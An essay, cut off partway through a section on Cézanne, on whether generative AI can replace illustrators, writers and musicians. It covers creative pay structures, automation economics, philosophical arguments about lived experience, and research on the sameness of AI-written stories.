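# Can generative AI replace creative professionals, and what do people bring to creative work that models lack?

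## What it would mean for AI to replace a creative professional

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video in response to a written prompt. Image generation reached the public in 2022, when companies released Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Illustrators, writers and musicians have argued ever since about whether these systems will put them out of work. Many artists, critics and philosophers say AI cannot replace creative professionals, because good creative work depends on something only people bring to it.

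A creative professional here is anyone who earns all or part of their living by making creative work. "Replace" is harder to define, and much of the disagreement comes from people using it for different events. It can mean that a café owner generates her own poster, that a publisher pays half the old fee for a cover, or that a games studio closes its art department. How much the artist loses in each case depends on how they were being paid.

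### How creative professionals earn

Some creative professionals, such as staff designers, newspaper writers and orchestral players, earn a salary, but an unusually large share are self-employed and are paid in separate amounts. According to the National Endowment for the Arts (2025), the US federal arts agency, 33% of American artists were self-employed in 2022, compared with 10% of the whole workforce.

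Illustrators most often earn money from commissions, which are fees for work that a client has ordered. *Illustrator pricing in 2026*, a survey by the creative-industry magazine Creative Boom, found that of the 342 illustrators who described their pricing, 174 charged per project, 96 mixed several methods, 41 charged by the day and 31 priced mainly by licence. If a tool lets an illustrator finish a job in half the time, they earn half as much for it on a day rate but the same amount on a project fee, at least until clients start to expect a discount. Several respondents said clients already do.

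Under a licence, the artist keeps the copyright and sells permission to use the work. In Creative Boom's *Top illustration agencies share their tips on negotiating contracts*, Clara Marcus of the agency Jacky Winter Group says the price depends on region, duration, medium and exclusivity. Jon Cockley of the agency Handsome Frank gives the example of a book cover that a publisher first licensed only for a British hardback. The illustrator then collected further fees for the paperback, the audiobook and the American, German, Spanish and Polish editions. Under a work-for-hire contract, the client would have owned the cover and the illustrator would have received only the first fee.

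Authors mostly live on royalties, a share of each sale. A publisher may pay some of these early, as an advance, and the author receives nothing more until the book's royalties have covered it. In the 2025 survey by the Australian Society of Authors, a third of respondents had received no advance, 60% reported one under $5,000, and 32% had earned enough royalties to cover theirs. Musicians also earn royalties, including from streaming, and fees for live performance. In *Global musicians face the same 'streaming paradox', new study finds* (Prey and de Rijk, 2026), 77% of the 1,198 musicians surveyed in five countries earned less than €10,000 a year from music, and streaming contributed very little of it.

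AI arrived in trades that already paid badly. CREATe, a British research centre on copyright, puts the median self-employed income of people whose main occupation is visual art at £12,500 a year. After inflation, that figure fell by 47.5% between 2010 and 2023, and for most of that period AI could not produce usable pictures.

### How a model turns a prompt into a work

Most people who read "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" can guess that the next word is "foolishness". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) uses Dickens's line to introduce language models, which make the same kind of prediction. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Developers feed it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), have it predict each next token,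 compare the prediction with the actual one, and adjust the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. They repeat this across an enormous body of writing. To produce new text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of this randomness, one prompt can yield many different stories.

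Image models learn from pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion's developers told the Copyright Office that they had used a filtered subset of two billion such pairs. Some image models predict pieces of an image one after another, as a language model does with words. Others, called diffusion models, train on pictures to which developers have added random noise, and learn to predict that noise so that the software can subtract it. A well-trained diffusion model can start with pure noise and a caption and produce a new picture by repeatedly subtracting noise. Music models work on the same general principles. Google's MusicLM, an early one, could turn a phrase such as "Berlin 90s techno with a low bass and strong kick" into audio.

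Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of chosen examples. With a few photographs of one dog, an image model can learn to put that dog in new scenes. With one illustrator's portfolio or one author's complete books, a developer can push a general model towards that person's style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning on high-quality books brought AI prose up to expert level. A model can retain anything from loose regularities of style to whole passages that it can reproduce word for word.

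### AI-generated and AI-assisted work

AI-generated work is made by a model, mostly from instructions, while AI-assisted work is made by a person who uses a model for part of it. *Cosmopolitan* presented its 2022 DALL-E cover as AI-generated, advertising that it "only took 20 seconds to make". A web designer who has a chatbot write standard code and then edits it is doing AI-assisted work.

What counts as replacing a creative professional is unclear, and depends on what people think creative work is. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) analysed 188 online articles and 19 product descriptions. Its main finding is that the press and technology companies treat the idea as the creative part and the execution as a cost to cut. On that view, someone who types a good prompt has done the creative work. The artists whose views do appear mostly reject this, because they make many of their decisions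 while making the work. The researcher Erickson, cited in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, studied firms that used AI and found that roles had changed but human labour had not been replaced, and that the human contribution to "AI-made" products had become hard to see.

Generative AI can help and harm the same person. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, of whom 21 used generative AI for their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 were in both groups. Economists call a tool a complement when it raises the value of the human work done with it, or the demand for that work. For these 13, generative AI was a complement in their own work but also competed with them in the market.

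### Four levels of substitution

Substitution means using AI output where someone would otherwise have bought human work. It can affect a single task, as when an illustrator generates reference images she used to buy from a photographer, or a finished work, as with the café poster. It can also affect a share of demand, if cafés in general order fewer posters from people while book publishers order as much as before. It can affect a whole occupation if too little paid work is left for people to make a living at it.

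Losses at one level may or may not carry over to the next. Suppose an illustrator completes 40 commissions a year, made up of 30 small pieces at £200, six magazine illustrations at £1,000 and four advertising jobs at £7,000, for a total of £40,000. (The £7,000 fee is plausible. Marcus suggests charging 250 to 400% of the creation fee when a client wants the full copyright, so it could be the price of a £2,000 drawing sold outright. The £40,000 total is far above what most illustrators earn.) Suppose also that each commission involves ten tasks of equal size, from reading the brief to sending the invoice.

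| What happens | Share of her tasks that AI takes over | Commissions lost | Income lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She uses AI for six of the ten tasks in every commission | 60% | 0 | £0 |
| Clients generate all the small pieces themselves | 75% | 30 | £6,000 (15%) |
| The advertisers generate theirs | 10% | 4 | £28,000 (70%) |
| Every client stays but pays a quarter less, knowing AI is an option | 0% | 0 | £10,000 (25%) |

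In the first two rows, AI takes over most of the tasks, but she still has a job. In the third, it takes over a tenth of the tasks, and she loses most of her income. In the last, the effect would not appear in a count of commissions.

Losing small jobs would not necessarily reduce the number of illustrators. If 100 such illustrators lose their small pieces, a £4 million market falls by £600,000. All 100 could stay and earn 15% less, or 15 could leave and the other 85 could earn what they did before. An illustrator who had only £200 jobs, as a beginner might, loses all their income from illustration in either case.

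### Displacement, cheaper production and new tasks

That arithmetic holds the number of commissions fixed, but economists would object that new technology changes that number. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) provides the standard framework, which treats production as a range of tasks, each done by people or by capital (machines and software). Automation moves tasks from people to capital (the displacement effect), but it also makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have the advantage also counteract displacement (the reinstatement effect).

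Acemoglu and Restrepo start from the identity that employers' total pay for labour equals value added (roughly, sales minus bought-in materials) times labour's share of it. In the simplest version of their model, labour's share is N − I, where machines do the tasks up to point I on a range and N is the range's upper end, which rises as people invent new tasks. Suppose labour's share in a studio business is 0.8 and automation halves it to 0.4. Value added must then double to bring total pay back to where it was. If new tasks lift the share to 0.5, value added needs to grow by only 60%. Neither amount of growth is guaranteed. Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that a technology can reduce labour demand even while it raises productivity, especially when it displaces low-paid workers and is only slightly better than they are.

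Whether sales grow enough to preserve jobs depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas imagines a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new method lets each make ten. If customers want about as many calculators as before, nine workers lose their jobs. If the lower price brings in more than ten times the orders, the firm hires more workers. Creative jobs can grow this way only if people remain part of production. If cafés generate their own posters, illustrators gain no work from it, even if demand for those posters rises a hundredfold.

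Partial automation can make the people who remain more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model jobs in which every task has to go well for the result to be worth much, so the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together. Suppose an illustrator has ten hours for a picture, the picture needs a concept and a rendering, and the quality of each equals the hours she gives it. Spending five hours on each yields 5 × 5 = 25. If AI does the rendering and she spends all ten hours on the concept, the result beats 25 as long as the AI's rendering scores above 2.5, half of what hers scored. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

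Combining several tasks in one job stops protecting a worker when AI can do all of them acceptably, and it may protect employees better than freelancers. Imas points out that a firm gains most from automating a job with few tasks left, because only then can it stop paying the wage. An employer relies on a staff designer for many tasks, whereas a client who buys a single drawing can replace all the work behind it by accepting a generated picture.

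New tasks are the hardest of the three to forecast. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. Correcting a model's drawings or fine-tuning a model on a studio's own archive would be new tasks. Such work may go to different people, at different pay. Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If AI automates the routine part of an occupation, those who stay may be fewer, more skilled and better paid. If it automates the expert part, more people can do the remaining work, for lower pay.

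### Exposure, and how to measure an effect

Exposure is the estimated share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. In the best-known estimate, which Imas summarises, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. By that measure, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half exposed. Composers score high on exposure indices and dancers very low.

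People routinely read these figures as forecasts of job loss. For example, the UN News headline *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) is based on the International Labour Organization's 2025 index and gives the share of workers whose jobs have some exposure. Párraga Pérez (2025) notes in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* that only 3.3% are in the highest category, and the ILO expected changes to jobs to be more likely than widespread losses. Gans and Goldfarb argue that adding up exposed tasks overstates displacement whenever the tasks depend on one another. Adding up tasks can also understate the damage, as it would for the illustrator, whose advertising clients accounted for a tenth of her tasks but 70% of her income.

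To learn what AI has done, as against what it could do, researchers have to separate it from everything else that was happening. A simple before-and-after comparison will not serve when British artists' incomes had been falling for a decade. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. With invented figures:

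- Illustrators' average income goes from £20,000 to £16,000, a fall of £4,000.
- Potters' average income goes from £18,000 to £17,000, a fall of £1,000.

The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two falls, £3,000 a year. This assumes that illustrators would have lost £1,000 even without image generators. No one can check this directly, though similar trends in the two groups in earlier years make it more believable. The estimate is also wrong if AI affects the comparison group, for instance because illustrators take up pottery and drive down its prices. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, similarly compares artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI.

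### The human-contribution argument

The case that AI cannot replace creative professionals takes many forms, but most of them fit one pattern, the human-contribution argument:

- **P1:** Good creative work needs something that people bring to it, such as lived experience (what someone knows from having undergone a thing, as distinct from having read about it), perception, or a connection with an audience.
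- **P2:** Models lack it.
- **P3:** Buyers notice the difference and pay for it.
- **Conclusion:** AI cannot replace creative professionals.

Defenders of the argument focus mostly on P1 and P2, which concern the work. The conclusion concerns a market, and only P3 connects the two. Even if a drawing by someone who has kept bees for twenty years contains something that no model could put there, a honey company that needs a label by Friday may not notice it or may not mind. Working illustrators disagree about how common such clients are. One respondent to the Creative Boom survey wrote that "people would rather get an AI to do it than pay a human now". Another thought clients were paying for taste that would "stand out more as the slop intensifies".

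P3 also requires more than it seems to. Suppose the honey company does notice, and would pay £150 more for the beekeeper's drawing than for a generated one. If the beekeeper charges £200 and the generated label costs almost nothing, the company will still choose the generated one. A preference for human work protects a job only when the extra amount the client would pay exceeds the difference in price, and that difference is now very large.

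The claim that AI cannot replace creative professionals can be about tasks or whole occupations. It is plainly false for tasks, since the Bangladeshi freelancers hand them over to AI every day. It is much easier to believe for whole occupations, because a minority of buyers who insist on human work could keep some version of the occupation going, even if most of its current members had to leave.

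The conclusion could also be true if P1 and P2 are both false. A model might write songs that no listener can tell from a songwriter's, and lack nothing that matters to a song's quality. Some people would still want the songwriter's songs because a person wrote them, just as a buyer may want an original painting and not a perfect copy. If enough of them paid extra for this (a human premium), songwriters would keep their living without writing better songs than the model. But these buyers would need some way other than listening to know who wrote a song.

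## Lived experience as the source of creative work

People most often say that artists bring lived experience to their work and that a model has none. The idea is much older than generative AI. Leo Tolstoy defended one version in the 1890s, the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood another in the 1930s, and the songwriter Nick Cave a third in January 2023, after a fan sent him a lyric written by ChatGPT. They disagree about what the artist's experience does for the work, and some of their versions hold up much better than others when tested.

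### Tolstoy, Collingwood and Cave

In *What Is Art?* (1897), Tolstoy argued that art exists to pass feelings from one person to another, not to give pleasure. The artist calls up a feeling they have lived through and finds lines, sounds or words that make other people feel it too, which Tolstoy called infection. His example is a boy who meets a wolf and later tells the story, feeling the fear again and making his listeners feel it. Tolstoy thought the artist must have felt the emotion but could invent the event. The boy's story would still be art if he had never met a wolf but had often been afraid of wolves and made up the meeting to share that fear.

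Tolstoy thought that how strongly art infects an audience with the artist's feeling depends above all on the artist's sincerity, because audiences resist a performer who feels nothing himself and is only trying to affect them. By his estimate, scarcely one in a hundred thousand of the works that educated people called art came from an emotion its author had felt. He judged that Beethoven's Opus 101 sonata failed this test, while the singing of the peasant women who welcomed his married daughter home passed it. He also listed the payment of professional artists among the causes of counterfeit art, which makes his theory awkward for a professional to borrow.

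In *The Principles of Art* (1938), Collingwood agrees that art has to do with emotion but denies that artists set out to arouse it in an audience. He considers arousing a chosen emotion a craft, like joinery or medicine. In the section "The Meaning of Craft", he defines craft as the power to produce a result conceived beforehand. A joiner knows the table's measurements before he cuts the wood. An artist starts with a disturbance he cannot identify ("I feel ... I don't know what I feel") and finds out which emotion it is by writing the poem. Since he cannot say what he is aiming at until he has it, there can be no technique for reaching it.

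Collingwood also distinguished expressing an emotion from describing it. Calling something "dreadful" puts it in a class with every other dreadful thing, whereas a poet wants to express a specific fear, with all its peculiarities. A craftsman aims to make a thing of a certain kind, so someone who wants to produce a standard emotion should show the audience typical things, such as kings who are "very royal" and cottages that are "very cottagesque". An artist wants one particular thing, for which "nothing will serve as a substitute."

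A client's brief specifies a result in advance, so on Collingwood's definitions most commissioned illustration, advertising copy and background music is craft, and he held that the means a craft uses can always be replaced by similar ones. His theory gives a reason to think that a model cannot do what a poet does, but an equally good reason to think that it could do much of what clients pay illustrators for. The distinction between art and craft is less clear than he made it, though. Michelangelo painted the Sistine ceiling to a pope's order, and an illustrator who starts from a brief may discover halfway through what she wants to say. Few philosophers now defend the whole theory. Collins notes in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression* that definitions of art as expression have largely fallen out of favour, although philosophers still argue about how music, for instance,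 can be expressive.

Nick Cave was sent a lyric that ChatGPT had written "in the style of Nick Cave". In its chorus, the singer calls himself sinner and saint, darkness and light, hunter and prey. Cave replied in *Issue #218 / January 2023* of The Red Hand Files, his newsletter answering readers' letters, that the song "sucks". He wrote that songs arise out of suffering, that "Data doesn't suffer", and that ChatGPT "has been nowhere, it has endured nothing". By suffering he mainly meant the struggle of making the song, more than hardship beforehand. He added that a song is great because it breaks with what its writer has done before, and that listeners recognise their own struggle in it.

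Collingwood would have said the lyric was bad because the model supplied features typical of songs in the style of Nick Cave, such as demons, angels' blood and an abyss. Cave did admit that he liked one line, about having the fire of hell in his eyes.

### The argument in premises

The case these writers make fills in the first two premises of the human-contribution argument:

- **E1:** Good creative work depends on its maker's lived experience.
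- **E2:** A model has no lived experience.
- **Conclusion:** A model cannot make good creative work.

"Depends on" could mean at least three things:

- **The material claim:** experience supplies what the work is about. A novelist who has never been in a battle does not know what to put in a battle scene.
- **The sincerity claim:** a work is good partly because its maker felt what it expresses.
- **The novelty claim:** experience is where new things come from, and a maker without it can only rearrange old ones.

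Tolstoy made the sincerity claim, and Cave makes both this claim and the novelty claim in his letter. Collingwood's view is closest to the novelty claim, since he thinks artists end up with something they could not have specified at the start.

E2 is open to dispute, because philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a model could have experiences of any kind. Some think the right organisation of information processing would be enough on any hardware, and others think experience requires a living body or some other feature of brains. Cave wrote only that "as far as I know" algorithms don't feel. The sincerity claim depends heavily on this dispute, since a system that feels nothing cannot be sincere in a sad song. The material claim depends on it much less, because even a model with an inner life has not been to war or buried a parent. The novelty claim hardly depends on it, because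 researchers can measure how varied a model's stories are without knowing whether the model felt anything while writing them.

### Can one learn an experience from descriptions?

The best-known thought experiment on this question was published by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. She then leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what seeing red is like, and he concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts there are, though he later gave up that conclusion. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary learns no new fact and only gains the abilities to recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. On either account, Mary gains something she could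 not get from books and television, and a novelist needs the ability to imagine things.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul applies the same idea to ordinary lives. Nobody can learn what durian tastes like from other people's reports, or know beforehand what having their own child will be like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative when it teaches a person something they could not have learned any other way, and personally transformative when it changes what they care about. Having a child can be both. On this view, a model that has read ten thousand memoirs of parenthood still doesn't know what having a child is like, just as Mary doesn't know what seeing color is like before she leaves her room.

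But a novel also consists of descriptions, which is a problem for the material claim. If words cannot convey what battle is like, a veteran's war novel cannot teach it to readers. If they can, a writer who has never fought can learn it from veterans' books, and perhaps a model can too.

One way to defend the claim that creative work draws its material from experience is to treat experience as a check on the writing. A veteran can draft a sentence, compare it with his memory and cut it if the battle was not like that. His readers can imagine the battle by combining experiences of their own, such as cold, noise and fear. On this view, words can convey a good deal to people who already have experiences to combine, but much less to something that has none.

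Stephen Crane is the standard example of how far such combining can go. He was born in 1871, six years after the American Civil War ended, and had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895), which takes place mostly in the head of a young private who runs away from his first fight. Crane read old soldiers' reminiscences in the *Century* magazine and, according to a friend, complained that the soldiers told what they had done but never how they had felt. He thought his sense of the rage of conflict came from playing football. One colonel claimed to have been with him at Antietam, a battle fought nine years before Crane was born. After reporting on the Greco-Turkish War of 1897, Crane told Joseph Conrad that war was as he had imagined it.

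A writer does not need to have undergone what he writes about, so the simple version of the material claim is false. A weaker version, that writers draw on feelings they have had, fits Crane well. He had certainly been frightened, tired and ashamed, even if no one had shot at him. He took the events from veterans' testimony and drew on his own life for the feelings, much as Tolstoy's boy who had never met a wolf drew on his own fear.

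A model's training data resembles Crane's pile of magazines but is many thousands of times larger. It includes letters, memoirs, court transcripts, and nurses' forum posts, which together hold far more detail than any one novelist could collect. But people don't write everything down, and the people who write differ from those who don't. If Crane was right about the old soldiers, a model trained only on their reminiscences would have the same gap in its knowledge that annoyed him, and no experience of football to help fill it. Today's models can also learn from Crane and later war novelists. A model can learn which sentences veterans tend to write, but it has no memory of battle to check a sentence against. It also can't know particular things that nobody has recorded, such as what one woman's grandmother kept in her kitchen drawer, unless someone like the granddaughter supplies them.

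These gaps should matter most to readers who have been there themselves. Others, like the honey company with its label, may never notice them.

### Does it matter whether the artist meant it?

In 1946 the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley published "The Intentional Fallacy", which attacks judging poems by what the poet thought or felt. They argued that if the poet succeeded in doing what he intended, the poem itself shows it, and if he failed, his word is evidence about a poem he didn't write. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, which has to work. They wanted critics to replace terms such as "sincerity" and "authenticity" with more precise ones, such as "unity" and "relevance". In a companion essay of 1949 they also ruled out the reader's emotional response as a standard, so the two essays together reject all of Tolstoy's test.

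Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author" (1967) that a text is a tissue of quotations from countless places in the culture. A writer can only mix what others have already written, and whatever unity the text has comes from the reader. People now cite this as a description of language models, but Barthes was writing about human authors like Balzac. If he was right, it is irrelevant that a model has no self to express, because a human author's self was never what made a text succeed.

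One of Tolstoy's own examples of true art gives the critics some support. It is a story by an unknown writer in a children's magazine, about a poor widow who goes out for yeast to make an Easter cake while a hen scatters the last of the white flour. Tolstoy could not put it down, and he concluded that the author had evidently felt the feeling he caught from it. He knew nothing about the author, so he was inferring sincerity from the story's effect on him. If a model had produced the story, he would have drawn the same inference and been wrong. Collingwood has a similar problem. He held that a reader who understands a poem expresses their own emotions in the poet's words, and that this is how we know the poet was expressing his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* describes artist and spectator as coming to know a state of mind together. But a grieving reader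 might find the right words for her grief in a generated poem, even though no poet was expressing grief in it.

One reply to the critics is that words have meaning only if someone means something by them. In a 1982 essay, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a walker on a beach who sees the waves leave a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand. They argued that the stanza only looks like language unless somebody wrote it. The comparison with models is imperfect because a model's sentences are not accidental. They derive from an enormous number of things that people did mean, and usually a person has asked for the text, chosen it from several versions and put their name to it.

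A better reply is that readers buy some kinds of writing for the author's experience. In 2006 the website The Smoking Gun showed that James Frey had invented parts of his addiction memoir *A Million Little Pieces*, and his publisher later agreed to refund readers who felt cheated, although the text had not changed. Wimsatt and Beardsley could say that a memoir is testimony as well as literature, and that testimony can be false whatever its literary merits. That seems right, and it means the sincerity claim holds for memoirs, personal essays, eulogies and some songs, but much less so for thrillers or jingles.

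Collingwood offers a different defence, arguing that insincerity shows in the work. Someone who already knows which emotion he wants doesn't search for it, but names it with a general word and tells the audience what to feel. Some evidence suggests that models write like this. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how training narrows models' fiction, cites research finding that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy, single-track plots. Those habits are close to what Collingwood meant by describing an emotion. But developers can try to train away a fault that shows on the page, and fine-tuning models on good books has had some success.

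In 2023 Cave said that artists who used AI were helping to erode "the world's soul", as MusicRadar recalls in *Rigidity breaks; flexibility endures*. He softened in July 2025, after the film-maker Andrew Dominik used AI to animate archive photographs for an anniversary video of Cave's song "Tupelo". Noise11's *Nick Cave Rethinks AI* (2025) quotes Cave as saying that his mind had changed "to some extent". The video was AI-assisted work by a friend, however, and Cave remained unhappy about machines that write songs. In *Issue #359 / April 2026* of The Red Hand Files he wrote that song generators "are – or soon will be – too good". He said their songs would be identical to human ones in presentation, perhaps even superior, and "entirely devoid of soul".

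Cave no longer objects that generated songs are bad. In the same letter, he says that we value music partly because we perceive the songwriter's struggle in it. But if generated songs will sound identical to human ones, nobody can perceive that struggle by listening. Cave has given listeners a reason to pay more for human-made songs, though he has abandoned the idea that they will hear the difference.

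### Where new work comes from

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) she separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and she distinguished kinds of creativity by how the new thing comes about. In later work she named them:

- **Combinational:** joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does.
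- **Exploratory:** working inside an existing style and finding things it allows that nobody has made yet, such as another good limerick.
- **Transformational:** changing the rules of the style, so that something becomes possible that the old rules excluded. One of her examples is Schoenberg's abandoning the home key.

Models routinely do the first two kinds. A model asked for a sonnet about a broken dishwasher will produce a combination that is probably new, in a form it has learned to explore. When Cave says that writing a song destroys what the writer has done before, he is asking for the transformational kind. Models are at some disadvantage there because they learn by predicting what people have already written and have no earlier work of their own to break with.

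The novelty claim also requires that lived experience produce the break with tradition. Schoenberg broke with the old harmony after years of writing music in a tradition whose composers were already straining it, and that is experience of a medium more than of suffering or joy. In *How Will AI Affect the Arts?* (Mackenzie, 2025), the psychologist Karim Jerbi asks where people could get creative ideas if not from their experience and their exposure to other works. Jerbi said in 2025 that models were still "to some extent stuck in the training data", but he also thought that a greater ability to make complex associations might let them compete with the most adventurous artists. On that view, the difference between people and models is one of degree.

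The originality of a single work is hard to measure, but researchers can much more easily collect a few hundred stories and measure how similar they are.

### Sameness in stories written by or with AI

Doshi and Hauser's (2024) experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* prompted much of this research. The 293 participants, who were not selected for writing skill, each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. Access to five ideas raised a story's score by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop it into a book.

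Before writing, the participants each listed ten words as different from one another as possible, a test of how widely someone's ideas range. Writers who scored high gained almost nothing from the AI ideas. Low scorers wrote stories that were 10.7% more novel when they had access to five ideas, and that seemed up to 26.6% better written, which brought them level with the high scorers.

Doshi and Hauser then compared the stories with one another using embeddings, lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a 100-point scale of similarity, access to one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of its group. That is a small shift, but it is roughly a tenth of the range of the unaided stories, which spanned only about eight points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer did better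 with AI while the stories as a group became less varied.

That experiment tested people whom an early model had helped, but later researchers have had models write the whole story. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared stories written by chains of six people with stories written by chains of six separate runs of GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by 2026. Each chain had a planner, a writer, then two rounds of reviewer and reviser. Raters who did not know the source gave the AI chains 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human chains 4.35. The human stories were more diverse, scoring 0.53 against the model's 0.19 on a measure defined as one minus the average similarity between a story and the others written to the same prompt. Two of the AI chains independently produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for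 the loss of his daughter.

Li and colleagues also used an AI judge to label what each contributor did to the story. About 22% of people's operations threw out or transformed parts of the plot, while 44% of the models' operations were paraphrasing. In one human chain, somebody ignored the plan and wrote about a young man asleep on a bench, and the next person turned the scene into an AI waking into its first stream of consciousness. The story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. This is a small-scale version of what Cave described, though the diversity measure also counts failures, because a draft unrelated to the prompt scores as diverse even if nobody rescues it.

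The result holds for newer models. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with amateurs who had posted stories on a Reddit forum for writing prompts. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a person and a different model, human judges picked the model's story 91% of the time. In a much larger automated comparison, most models' two attempts at the same prompt were closer to each other than to a story from another source in 80 to 90% of cases. For people the figure was 31%, below the 50% expected by chance, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the strongest models write a sort of average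 story that resembles each human story a little but lacks the differences among them.

Part of that gap comes from comparing stories by different people with stories by a single model. One novelist's two attempts at the same prompt would probably be alike as well. The similarity between different companies' models is harder to explain this way. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), the most popular Chinese models all produced novels with much the same plot, in which a hero sets out, conquers his enemy and triumphs.

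Researchers can easily overstate how similar models' answers are, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, their answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this finding, 80.5% of the responses they collected used the river, and the rest included many less common answers, such as pickpocket, glacier and candle. Jiang and colleagues had also treated very similar pairs of answers as a sign of convergence, but between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas were just as similar, merely because they answered the same question.

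Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection is that nobody had asked people the same thing. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might have picked it just as often. They ran a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the answers they had paid people for came from AI. The two studies of short stories, by Li and colleagues and by Thennal D K and Hatzel, do include a human comparison, and it favours people by a wide margin.

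Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, prompted models with the biographies of invented authors and found that the resulting longer fiction was less homogeneous than a set of high-status human novels. The human novels may be alike partly because publishers and critics had already selected them for similar qualities. Still, the result suggests that how similar model-written stories are to one another depends a good deal on the prompt and on the writing they are compared with.

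### Whether the sameness comes from lacking a life

Most researchers look beyond the lack of lived experience to explain why models write alike. If that lack were the cause, better engineering should not help much. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, a stage called post-training. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) attributes the low diversity of models' writing largely to this stage. Raters reward certain kinds of answer, and the model learns to give only those. Thennal D K and Hatzel compared three versions of one small model, saved at successive points in its post-training, and found that the earliest repeated itself least. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models that have been through the later stages of post-training show less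 variety in their concepts than the versions they started from, and far less than human populations.

On this explanation, the model first learns from the writing of millions of people with very different lives, and then its developers narrow its output. The sameness would therefore result from design choices, and would be little evidence that creative work needs lived experience.

This narrowing has been hard to undo through prompting, though. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible, but this helped little. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that instructions to be more creative slightly raised the variety of models' answers, but people's answers still varied more. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery cut the most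 common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but they could not show that the number of distinct ideas had risen. Retraining may work better. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* describes a method that made stories more varied without lowering their quality.

For a creative professional, it matters in the meantime which clients would notice the sameness. A café owner has no reason to care that a café in another town has a similar poster. An editor who reads two hundred submissions a month will notice within the first week, and an advertiser trying to look different from its rivals has to care. So, as far as the evidence supports the novelty claim, the advantage goes to people whose clients buy in bulk or need to stand out.

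Lived experience may not keep many creative professionals in work. In a second study by Li and colleagues, a person did one step in each chain of story-writing steps and AI did the rest. When the person wrote only the plan, the final stories were more diverse than those from all-AI chains, and their creativity ratings stayed as high. When the person did the revising, diversity also rose, but the ratings fell. The best arrangement therefore used one person, where the all-human chain had used six. The researchers recruited the planners from the public online, so a client with her own idea might be able to write the plan herself.

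## Perception, the body and judgement

If a person's contribution to a story is the idea, a client can often supply it without a professional. Some philosophers think people contribute through making the work instead. They hold that drawing or playing music is a way of perceiving, and that artists notice things while they work that nobody could have put in a brief. On this version of P1, good work needs a maker who acts, looks at the result, and acts again.

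### Making as a way of seeing

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty begins his essay "Cézanne's Doubt" (1945) by reporting that the painter Paul Cézanne needed 100 sessions for a still life and 150 sittings for a portrait. The art dealer Ambroise Vollard, who sat for him 115 times, once asked about two spots on the hands where the canvas was still bare. Cézanne replied that if he filled them by guesswork, he might have to repaint the whole picture starting from there. He abandoned the portrait, saying that he was not dissatisfied with the shirt front.

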